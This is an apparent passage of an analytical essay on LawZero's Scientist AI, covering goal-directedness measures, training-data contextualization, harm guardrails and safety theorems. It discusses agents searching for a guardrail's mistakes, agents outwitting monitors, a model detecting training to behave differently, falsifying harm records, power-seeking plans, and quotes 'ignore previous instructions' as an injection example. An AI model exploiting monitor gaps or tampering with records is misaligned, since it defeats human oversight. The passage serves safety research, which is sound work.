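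The results show that a harmless-looking change in training can make a predictor exploit its influence. They don't show how much real news services change their users, because the researchers built an environment where recommendations had that effect. The experiments did not involve language models, but language models now work under some of the same conditions. Companies compare successive versions, and developers may train later ones on model writing that people have posted online.

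### How to measure goal-directedness

A system can influence the world without pursuing a goal. For example, a rock of the right size will block a pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

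One example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If researchers then put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, a mouse that is an agent will start going left once it has had a chance to learn of the change. Researchers can therefore discover the mouse's goal by changing how its choices lead to outcomes.

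By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would operate as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, most systems trained by reinforcement learning don't adapt to such changes once training ends, but the training process would have produced a different system if the change had been present during training. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished system.

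The causal test is harder to interpret for a chatbot, because a user can tell it in a prompt that the cheese has moved. If its answer changes, the chatbot may be pursuing cheese, or it may be predicting what a sensible mouse would do in a story. The test shows that the behaviour responds to consequences, but not whether the goal belongs to the model or to the character.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does. They consider imaginary agents at every possible level of success at that goal, from one that always makes the worst choice, through one that acts at random, to one that always makes the best choice. They then find the one whose behaviour fits best. For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

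MEG = E[log *p*(*a*)] − log(1/*n*),

where *p*(*a*) is the probability that the best-fitting agent gives to the action the system takes, and E means the average over those actions. MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, because each imaginary agent is as random as its level of success allows.

Suppose a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random would give log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

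The measure correctly gives a weather model a score of 0 for any goal about rain, because the model cannot affect the rain. But the score depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers choose. A system that always gives the same output for a given input can get the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as producing those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little. They may also miss a strong goal if they look at the wrong outcome. To calculate the score, they have to try out different behaviour in the system's environment, and they have only done so in small artificial worlds.

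Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities when someone gives it a goal. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height, then calculated how tall a tower it should be able to build with that skill. If random towers average 15 cm, the model should be able to reach 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm, its score is 2/3.

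They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that were available in early 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then took only one measurement. Encouraging the models to try hard helped only a little. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was its whole task. When it also had to plan the arrangement, it did no better than other models, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

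The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before acting because these often invented the environment's replies. The results are therefore a poor guide to later agents. They also concern only the goal in the prompt. A model that took few measurements may have been less committed to building the tower, or it may have learned in training to finish quickly.

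*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good performance will become weaker evidence of good intentions as models improve. A system with other aims may be helpful because being helpful serves those aims.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers can investigate whether goals come from pretraining or from reinforcement learning by comparing models before and after each stage. Most comparisons are less precise, because post-training usually combines several methods. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists imitation of selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and training against a written description of how the model should behave. Any of these methods could explain a difference between a base model, which has only had pretraining, and a finished chatbot.

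*The Assistant Axis* finds that, in several models, the default assistant differs from other characters along one main direction in the network's internal activity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* finds that post-training changes how strongly a trait appears without erasing the direction behind it. Most of the weakening occurred during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Some traits therefore exist before any reinforcement learning, and later training can weaken them.

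*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating text themselves, while base models cannot. This ability depends on the assistant character, and none of 22 substitute characters had the same effect. The ability might be useful to an agent, but having it is not the same as having a goal.

These results fit the view that pretraining teaches a model many characters and post-training turns one of them into a stable assistant, but they don't isolate what reinforcement learning adds. The evaluation by Everitt and colleagues doesn't either, because it covered only finished chatbots. The chatbots' scores could reflect planning they learned from human text, persistence that reinforcement learning rewarded, or a preference for short answers that some other stage introduced.

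Researchers could make a better comparison by saving copies of one model after pretraining, after training it to imitate sample conversations, and after reinforcement learning, then giving every copy the same block tasks. The score adjusts for ability on each part of a task, so a base model that performs poorly would not automatically count as having no goals. But this would measure only how the copies pursue a goal they are given. To find a goal that nobody gave them, researchers would first have to guess which outcomes to watch.

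## How is the Scientist AI meant to predict without pursuing goals?

LawZero designed the Scientist AI to avoid picking up goals through imitation, learned search or selection for influence. Its researchers want to rewrite the training data so that the system explains what people say instead of imitating it, and to exclude any training signal that depends on what happens after the system answers. They also offer a theorem meant to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident.

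*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It sets out requirements for such a predictor and proves some results about any system that meets them, but it does not include a working system.

### Following one false claim

An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "the Earth is flat" becomes slightly more likely to write it. Suppose that in its training text the words "the Earth is" continue with "round" 990 times and with "flat" 10 times. Training then pushes the probability of "flat" towards 1%. If the training text gains another 980 copies of the claim, that probability rises towards 50%. A real model also uses the surrounding text, so it can learn that flat-Earth websites and astronomy textbooks continue the sentence differently. But the probability it gives is still the chance that a word comes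 next in a certain kind of document. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if such claims flooded the internet, every copy would make the problem worse and harder to fix afterwards.

LawZero's remedy is *contextualization*, which rewrites training text to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The flat-Earth sentence might become "The Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the Earth is not flat. Text that makes no claim can be rewritten the same way, so "Hello!" becomes a statement that a certain person said "Hello!".

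Only direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements go into the data as plain facts. Everything else counts as communication. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) put even the claims in scientific papers in that category. But LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies this rule more loosely. It lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although no instrument measures that directly. Someone therefore has to decide which scientific conclusions are settled. Mistakes are especially harmful because the system treats plain facts as certain, and no amount of contrary evidence can lower their probability. To deal with rare errors, Bengio and colleagues recommend checks on the data and more cautious answers.

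The *Predictor* learns from these records. It takes a statement *y* and some context *x*, and returns the probability that *y* is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting beliefs and the data:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *P*₀ stands for the starting beliefs and *D*ₙ for the *n* training records. The starting beliefs cover a huge range of causal models, which are programs that specify how events depend on one another, and favour the shorter ones.

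"The Earth is flat" never appears in the data as a plain fact, so the Predictor has to infer its probability from other evidence. Suppose, again with invented values, that it starts with even odds, that a satellite measurement is 1,000 times as likely if the Earth is round, and that a believer's post is 1.1 times as likely if the Earth is flat. Together, these lower the odds of a flat Earth to 1.1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%.

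Contextualization alone doesn't prevent many posts from misleading the Predictor. If it treated a hundred posts as independent evidence, each would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 1.1, and together they would raise the probability to 93%. The Predictor has to account for the fact that most of the posts have a common cause, such as a few popular videos, and would have appeared whatever the Earth's shape.

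A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes hidden causes of this kind. For one of the posts, it might propose that the author watched the videos, distrusts space agencies or is joking. It must also include the claim itself, "the Earth is flat", as a candidate. The Predictor then assigns each candidate a probability, so it is trained to estimate whether claims are true as well as why people make them.

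The Explainer also helps to answer questions. Suppose a user asks how likely the society is to repeat its claim next year, and the Explainer suggests that the members sincerely believe it. The Predictor considers this 90% likely. It puts the chance of repetition at 95% if they are sincere and 60% if they aren't. The answer is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915.

In practice, the system would sample several sets of hidden statements and average the results. It could therefore give a probability of 91.5% that the society will call the Earth flat and 0.1% that the Earth is flat.

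Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator. The Explainer can produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. Because the design relies mostly on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues would not build it from an existing language model, which has already learned from text without these labels.

The Predictor can still imitate people when asked. If a user asks what a certain author would write next, Bengio expects it to answer much as a language model would. He suggests avoiding this by asking only whether statements are true. Fornasiere and colleagues would go further and stop the public from asking how agents would behave, since "what would an expert chemist do in my position?" is a request for instructions.

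### Deciding whether to release an answer

A scaffold passes users' questions to the Predictor and decides what to do with the answers. For example, if the Predictor gave a 0.1% probability that the Earth is flat, the scaffold could release that answer without difficulty.

Forecasts that affect what they forecast need more care. The scaffold looks for a number that the Predictor would still give if that number were published. If there are several, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, where 10%, 60% and 90% all meet this condition, it could publish 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the least committal forecast, which would probably be 60%. They also say that getting accurate answers to such what-if questions remains an open problem.

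The *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The scaffold then returns "noprediction" instead of a number.

The exact rule compares releasing an answer with withholding it. Let *p*₁ be the estimated chance of harm if the scaffold releases the answer and *p*₀ the chance if it doesn't. The guardrail calculates the rise in log-odds,

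Δ = log[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − log[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)],

and withholds the answer if Δ is at least some threshold α. Suppose an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.4%. The log-odds rise from −6.91 to −5.52, a difference of about 1.39, so a threshold of 1 withholds the answer. An answer that raised the chance only to 0.2% would give a difference of 0.69 and get through.

A threshold of 1 blocks answers that multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. The guardrail can therefore block a small increase in the probability of harm when harm is unlikely, but allow a much larger increase when the risk is already high. For example, it would release an answer that raised the chance of harm from 30% to 40%, because that adds only 0.44 to the log-odds. Designers could fix this by also limiting *p*₁ itself.

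Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Ten answers that each add 0.5 to the log-odds would all pass the rule for single answers, but if their effects add up, the chance of harm rises from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, *A*_safe, on the added risk from the whole deployment. They acknowledge that the rule for single answers doesn't guarantee that the deployment stays within this limit, so designers have to check or assume that it does.

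The rule also assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice. That is reasonable when someone asks about toxins, but not when a doctor urgently needs to know whether two drugs are safe together. The paper leaves such cases for separate analysis.

### Training that ignores what happens next

A training process has *consequence invariance* if it never favours a predictor for the real-world effects of its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, but it trains on a fixed set of past records, so training does not favour it for making its own forecasts come true.

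Developers would therefore have to avoid training the Predictor on the errors of its published forecasts, or choosing between saved copies by how well they did in use. This would remove the selection that led Krueger and colleagues' simple programs to influence their own data, but it would be a real sacrifice, since companies usually want to keep whichever version works best for their customers. Events after deployment can still be added to a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

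Bengio and colleagues also express the idea as a symmetry. The symmetry covers any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that hasn't been tossed. An invariant predictor gives the same answer to a question and to its relabelled version. They prove that the ideal posterior has this property. A partly trained network probably won't, because its errors on the two versions will differ. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only that the training process treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike.

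The main example is a random walk. A counter sits on a whole number and moves one step right or left at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any probability announced in that range becomes correct, so accuracy cannot determine which one the predictor should announce.

Suppose a predictor gives a forecast of 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. All its forecasts are accurate, yet they drive the counter towards 10. Starting from 0, the counter takes 20 steps on average to reach 10.

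The symmetry rules out a predictor that steers towards 10. Swapping right and left turns position 5 into −5, so an invariant predictor must give a rightward step from 5 the same probability as a leftward step from −5. The steering predictor outputs 75% for a rightward step from 5, so to be invariant it would have to output 25% for a rightward step from −5. But it outputs 75% there too, because −5 is also below 10. At 0, which is its own mirror image, an invariant predictor must output 50%.

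However, the symmetry doesn't prevent a predictor from steering the counter to 0. A predictor can announce 25% whenever the counter is above 0 and 75% whenever it is below, which passes the mirror test and keeps pulling the counter back to 0. The symmetry also gives only limited protection against steering towards other targets. An invariant predictor could pull the counter towards 10 from any positive value, as long as it pulled equally hard towards −10 from the corresponding negative value. If the counter started at 5, it would very probably reach 10.

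In a variation, the counter moves around a circle from a random starting point. No position is then special, so an invariant predictor cannot steer towards any of them. In the real world, the protection this symmetry gives depends on how many alternatives to a harmful outcome the starting beliefs treat as equivalent to it. A future in which an AI system obtains more computing power, for example, has no obvious equivalent. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence a critical caveat but do not analyse it. The plain rule against rewarding consequences doesn't need such equivalents, so it is probably more useful to developers than the formal version.

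### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Training could produce harmful behaviour by accident, even if nothing in it rewards such behaviour. LawZero thinks the beginning and end of training are safe, because a network with random settings has no coherent goals and the posterior that training is meant to approach has no preferences about outcomes. The theorem concerns the imperfect Predictors in between.

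Designers must first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than *A*_safe, compared with releasing no answers. Bengio and colleagues then sort Predictors into *loss bands*, groups with about the same total training error.

*R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are still random. *C*_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. The theorem says that at every step of training,

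probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Within each band, the dangerous fraction starts at no more than *R*_shell, and training multiplies it by at most *C*_bad, so it ends at no more than *R*_shell × *C*_bad. The overall probability is an average of these fractions, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band, so it has the same upper bound.

The theorem's usefulness depends on the two numbers, which nobody can currently calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that *R*_shell is one in a billion. If *C*_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C*_bad is a billion, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. The theorem requires only that *C*_bad be finite.

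Bengio and colleagues expect *R*_shell to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. The Predictor would have to miss the danger perhaps 100 times per user, or 10,000 times in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all.

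Bengio and colleagues say this calculation is only a rough illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But a neural network's errors are often closely related. If a Predictor learned that messages without medical terms are harmless, this one false rule might produce most of the 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors learned the same rule, the dangerous fraction could be close to 1%. They accept that a systematic error like this would make a Predictor dangerous, but argue that such errors must also be rare.

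Bengio and colleagues start from the fact that typical random networks have no goals, but this is weak evidence about networks with low training error, which matter most. Almost no network with random settings predicts the world well. The very few that did so by luck would need to contain a lot of useful machinery, possibly including the kind of search that Hubinger and colleagues worried about. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need the stronger claim that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of training error. They argue that even a Predictor with a hidden search process would have to make a particular pattern of errors on safety questions to be dangerous, and that most ways of reaching the same total error would not fit that pattern.

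### Why training might not make things worse

Bengio and colleagues assume a limit on *C*_bad and argue that it should be small, but they don't prove this. They reason that consequence invariance removes any signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared a feature it rewards, such as coherence.

An appendix estimates how much of this accidental help can occur before the argument fails. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one direction for each way of being wrong. Suppose there are 10,000 directions and 100 of them matter for a certain harm. If the arrow points in a random direction, on average 1% of its squared length lies in those 100. If a Predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 10%, the appendix's formula puts the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous below one in 10^313.

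According to the appendix, the logarithm of *C*_bad, the factor by which training accidentally multiplies the dangerous fraction, should grow with the number of harm-related directions. With 100 of them, *C*_bad might be something like *e*^100, or about 10^43. That would still leave a chance of only about one in 10^270, so if this picture is right, *C*_bad doesn't need to be small in absolute terms.

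The result depends much more on the assumption that errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Training penalises some errors heavily and others hardly at all, so large errors will tend to collect in the directions where the penalty is weakest. Bengio and colleagues warn that their estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in those directions. To prevent this, they require training to include plenty of questions about harm.

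Readers who reject the limit on *C*_bad can use a simpler result instead. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded answers become as safe as the posterior's. This result avoids the question of accidents in training, but it doesn't cover a Predictor whose developers stop training early, as they always must.

Researchers could try to refute the argument by training many Predictors and searching each band for dangerous ones. If they found many, that would show that *R*_shell is too large. A search of a few thousand networks that found none would prove little, because it could miss dangerous Predictors that make up one in a million, and even that fraction could be too high for a system with a large *C*_bad.

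### What the safety case leaves open

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization should produce, but give no complete method for producing it. Such a method would have to correctly attribute text from across the internet, including jokes, forged documents and quotations within quotations. The labels should help against some attacks. For example, an instruction on a web page to "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that someone wrote those words, and the Predictor has no reason to obey it. But an attacker who could fool the labelling process might insert false statements as facts, and the paper doesn't rule this out.

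The labels also have to keep their meaning on subjects where the data contain few plain facts. "It is true that this policy is fair" might come to mean "educated people would call this policy fair". Bengio named this sort of drift when asked which part of the plan might fail. The paper argues that a hidden statement has to fit a lot of evidence at once, including paraphrases, translations and contradictions, so a distorted meaning should make the Predictor's explanations worse. This seems likely for the shape of the Earth, which affects many observations, such as flight times and eclipses, but the argument is less convincing for fairness, because the main evidence there is what people say.

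The theorem also measures harm using the posterior, which reflects only what can be learned from the training data. If nobody has recorded that a new compound is poisonous, a Predictor that helps people make it may still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues chose this standard because it gives training a fixed target, which it can get closer to with more computing power. They treat separately the question of whether the data contain enough information about the dangers. They also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the starting beliefs to steer the result.

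The argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor, and the announcement describes its result as "not an absolute guarantee". The exclusion of honest mistakes is important because a single wrong estimate about a dangerous virus could cause a disaster without any coordination. The announcement also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which goes too far. Honest prediction may well support both, but a guardrail that withholds useful answers and a ban on learning from outcomes both have drawbacks.

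The Predictor might also have learned something that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Bengio's partial solution is to sort answers into true, false and unknown. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the system may output "unknown" for a question it could have answered, but it will not confidently assert something false. A guardrail can handle this by treating "unknown" as a reason to refuse.

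Harm is usually uncertain, so Bengio would also ask the Predictor about the probability of harm. Whether an action will injure someone may have no definite answer yet, but the statement "the posterior probability that this action will injure someone is below 1%" is either true or false, given the data. The guarantee of caution still applies only in the limit, and its proof also assumes that the Predictor comes close to the posterior on the questions people actually ask.

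Bengio and colleagues say that the Explainer helps too, because it turns hidden reasoning into statements that people can read and the Predictor can score. They concede that a network may hold knowledge that it never puts into words. In the worst case, a search process inside the network could produce sensible explanations while giving false assurances about safety. They answer that such a process would have to make consistently coordinated errors, which the theorem makes unlikely. Their defence against hidden knowledge therefore depends on the same unmeasured quantities as the rest of the safety case.

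### Can a system learn causes without acting?

The Scientist AI is supposed to explain the world through causes, but critics doubt that it can, because it learns from records and runs no experiments. Suppose the records show that people who take iron supplements are more tired than others. Iron might cause tiredness, tired people might take iron, or anaemia might lead to both. A researcher can find out whether iron is the cause by giving supplements to people at random, but a system that only reads records may be unable to tell.

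Passive learning can sometimes reveal causes. The training data would include thousands of experiments that people have already done, including randomised trials of iron. Causes also come before their effects, and Bengio and colleagues build this constraint into their causal models. People's ordinary descriptions of causes provide further evidence, since they are often right.

The objection is much stronger for questions that nobody has tested. Fornasiere and colleagues say that when two theories fit the evidence equally well, the Scientist AI averages their predictions and does not try to find out more. If one theory gives a new drug an 80% chance of working and the other gives it 20%, the answer is 50%. That answer is honest, but a patient would prefer that someone test the drug in a trial. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or separate program code can run the experiment and add its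 results to the next dataset. This is a reasonable answer about safety, but it means the Predictor will probably learn more slowly than a system that chooses its own experiments and learns from them immediately.

The Explainer may also fail to generate the right explanation. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind that language models can choose among known explanations but cannot invent a really new one. Before Einstein, astronomers attributed a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy thinks an AI that learned by reducing its errors would have done the same instead of rethinking space and time.

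His argument is about language models, and LawZero would train its Explainer differently. But the Explainer also proposes causes in ordinary language, so it might share the weakness. That would limit its value for safety as well as science, because a guardrail cannot properly weigh a danger that neither component has represented.

### What researchers have tested so far

Little direct evidence supports any of this. LawZero's research page lists no experiments on the Predictor or on contextualization, although the page is incomplete and omits the theorem paper. LawZero (2026) announced in July that donated computing power would support training and evaluating core components at scale, which suggests that much of this work still lay ahead.

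*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests ordinary language models on one of the skills the Scientist AI would need, using statistical problems with a known Bayesian answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models could calculate the posterior exactly and stay consistent over more than ten pieces of data. With tools, they could also approximate posteriors that are too complicated to calculate exactly.

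This makes it more plausible that an AI system could update its beliefs correctly. But the problems had definite right answers, unlike most questions about policy or medicine. Developers of reasoning models also rely heavily on rewards for outcomes, so the result doesn't show that a system can learn the skill under LawZero's restrictions.

In an experiment relevant to hidden behaviour, LawZero's researchers disturbed the internal activity of several language models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, which developers have used during training to switch off parts of a network at random. A network that recognised dropout might therefore be able to detect when it was in training, and could behave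 differently afterwards. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this, and the Predictor would not be an ordinary language model, but the result gives developers a reason to test for signals that reveal training.

Researchers can begin testing the design before the complete system exists. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. They also propose asking the model about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, then rewording or translating the question to see whether the probabilities stay consistent. Another test could add hundreds of copied flat-Earth posts to the data. If contextualization and the Explainer work as intended, the model should become more confident that people will repeat the claim that the Earth is flat, but hardly more confident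 that the claim is true.

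## What happens when a non-agent is used inside an agent?

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent. The program lists possible actions, queries the predictor for the probability that each will achieve a goal, carries out the one with the highest probability, adds the result to its next query, and repeats. LawZero's Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the program has to store the results. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that feeding outputs and new observations back into later queries would turn the Scientist AI into an agent, which they wanted to avoid when using it as a pure predictor.

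Suppose a company uses such a program to get its website working again within an hour. Harm here means permanently losing customers' data, and the Predictor gives these invented estimates:

| Action | Chance of success | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 60% | 0.1% |
| Restore last night's backup | 80% | 2% |
| Switch off the security checks and rebuild the database | 95% | 10% |

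If the program considers only success, it switches off the security checks. With a harm limit of 5%, it restores the backup. With a limit of 1%, it restarts the server, which leaves a 40% chance that the site stays down.

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio suggested asking for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. The program in this example would also need a separate limit on harm. If success and harm are independent, the three actions have a 59.9%, 78.4% and 85.5% chance of achieving both goals, so the program would still pick the most dangerous one.

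### What stays safe

The Predictor can stay honest throughout. Nobody has retrained it, and its estimates are as accurate as they would be if a person read them. The goal is written in ordinary code, where an auditor can find it. But the program chooses actions for their expected effects, so the whole system is an agent by LawZero's definition. It pursues whatever goal its user sets, and a criminal could use the same loop to break into the website. Bengio acknowledged in the interview that someone could also remove the guardrail.

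The incentive to seek power also returns, because the Predictor will often correctly estimate that a plan is more likely to work if the system has more computing power and nobody can interrupt it. Bengio and colleagues warned in their 2025 paper that asking for action plans could bring back these risks even without a reward function, because choosing plans that are likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward.

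Developers could also damage the Predictor's honesty by training it on how well its own actions turned out, which would break the rule of consequence invariance. In the interview, Bengio said the system could learn the effects of actions from records of any agent's behaviour, without being rewarded for its own successes.

### Checking another agent's actions

A company that already has an agent can add the Predictor just to estimate harm. The agent proposes an action, and the Predictor estimates the chance that it would break a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation. Ordinary code blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. If the rule forbids "damaging customer data", for example, restoring an old backup might count as damage because it erases today's orders. The guardrail can take that reading into account even if no one has settled the definition.

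Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies currently use two kinds of monitor, small classifiers and full language models. A small classifier may be easy for a more intelligent agent to outwit, while a full language model may have hidden goals and approve actions it should block. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, mentioned that Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself. A Predictor with no stake in the outcome would avoid that conflict of interest.

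Wiblin estimated that training an equally capable Predictor would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio broadly agreed. Bengio also thought that a guardrail might need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. But a company that saved money by using less computing power might end up with another monitor that its agent could outwit.

Blocking an action also has to be safe. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent needs a cautious default for when the guardrail blocks an action. Leaving a website down for another hour is usually safe, but a self-driving car on a motorway cannot do nothing.

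### Putting a limit on the true risk

A single estimate can hide disagreement between theories. Suppose the Predictor's 2% estimate of harm from restoring the backup is a weighted average of three possibilities. The backup has a 70% chance of being complete, which makes the restoration harmless, a 25% chance of being slightly out of date, which carries a 2% risk of harm, and a 5% chance of being damaged, which carries a 30% risk. A limit of 5% allows the restoration because the average is below it, but if the backup is damaged, the company has accepted a 30% risk.

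Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for an upper limit on the risk under the true theory when nobody knows which theory is true. They compared the problem to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee's highest risk estimate must be at least as high as that member's. The guardrail can ignore members whose theories fit the evidence badly.

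Their simpler result assumes that observations are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts and selects the theory with the largest product. For the backup, the products are 0, 0.005 and 0.015, so it selects the damaged-backup theory and uses its estimate of 30%. After enough observations, the selected theory's estimate will never be lower than the true risk. The proof does not establish how many observations are enough. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions.

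The other result drops that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. It then uses the highest estimate among those it kept. If α is 0.1, it drops the damaged-backup theory, which has only 5% of the total, and estimates the risk at 2%. If α is 0.01, it keeps that theory and estimates 30%. The guarantee requires

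α < δ × *P*(τ\*),

where *P*(τ\*) is the probability that the true theory had before any data came in. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate then never falls below the true risk, for any action at any time.

Both results assume that the system gives the true theory a starting probability above zero and can calculate the probabilities exactly. The second guarantee also requires a very small α. If the true theory's starting probability is one in a thousand and the designers want 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.00005. A theory detailed enough to describe the real world would probably start with a far lower probability, which would require an even smaller α. The guardrail would then have to take some very unlikely theories into account, including ones that wrongly predict harm from harmless actions.

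This kind of caution does help when one theory predicts when people are harmed and another predicts when harm is recorded. No data can distinguish the two theories as long as the records are accurate. Bengio and colleagues show that if α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories. It can therefore block an agent's first attempt to falsify the records, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

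### The exploding bandit

They tested these guardrails in a small game. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times and receives a noisy reward after each choice. Every option has some of ten features, and the agent has to learn which features raise the reward. It starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, one for each possible answer. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. The options with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, much as a company's most profitable action may be its least safe.

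Across 10,000 games, a guardrail given the true theory prevented nearly all explosions when its risk limit was low. With a limit of 10% per choice, explosions were common even though its risk estimates were correct. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The guardrail based on the second result rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. It rejected little when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the simpler result, whose assumptions were false in this game, was about as cautious as the one with a low α.

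A separate test used options with a 50% chance of exploding. With a high α, the guardrail usually underestimated their danger. The theorem still held because the guardrail overestimated risk often enough elsewhere, mostly for options that were fairly safe anyway.

The experiment shows that the guarantee can greatly reduce usefulness, even when a computer can list every theory. It doesn't show how well the guardrails would resist a clever opponent, because the agent chose options by their expected reward and never learned how the guardrail worked.

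### Searching for the guardrail's mistakes

Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. If an agent proposes one harmful action, the guardrail will almost certainly block it. If the agent can try 10,000 variations and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get through. With 50,000 variations, the chance is over 99%.

An agent can get harmful actions past a guardrail without wanting to cause harm, by searching for actions that achieve its goal and get approved. If harmful shortcuts work better than safe methods, the search will favour harmful actions that the guardrail has misjudged. Bengio compared this to jailbreaks, the prompts that people use to get round a chatbot's restrictions. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, with access to the guardrail's past decisions, might learn where the guardrail's gaps are. He called the completely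 adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect.

LawZero's 2026 theorem does not solve this problem, because it relies on coordinated errors being rare. A searching agent can coordinate the Predictor's scattered errors by choosing the questions it gets wrong. Dangerous Predictors might then be common. Bengio and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they exclude adversarial questions from their argument, but this exclusion greatly limits how far the theorem applies when a Predictor guards someone else's agent.

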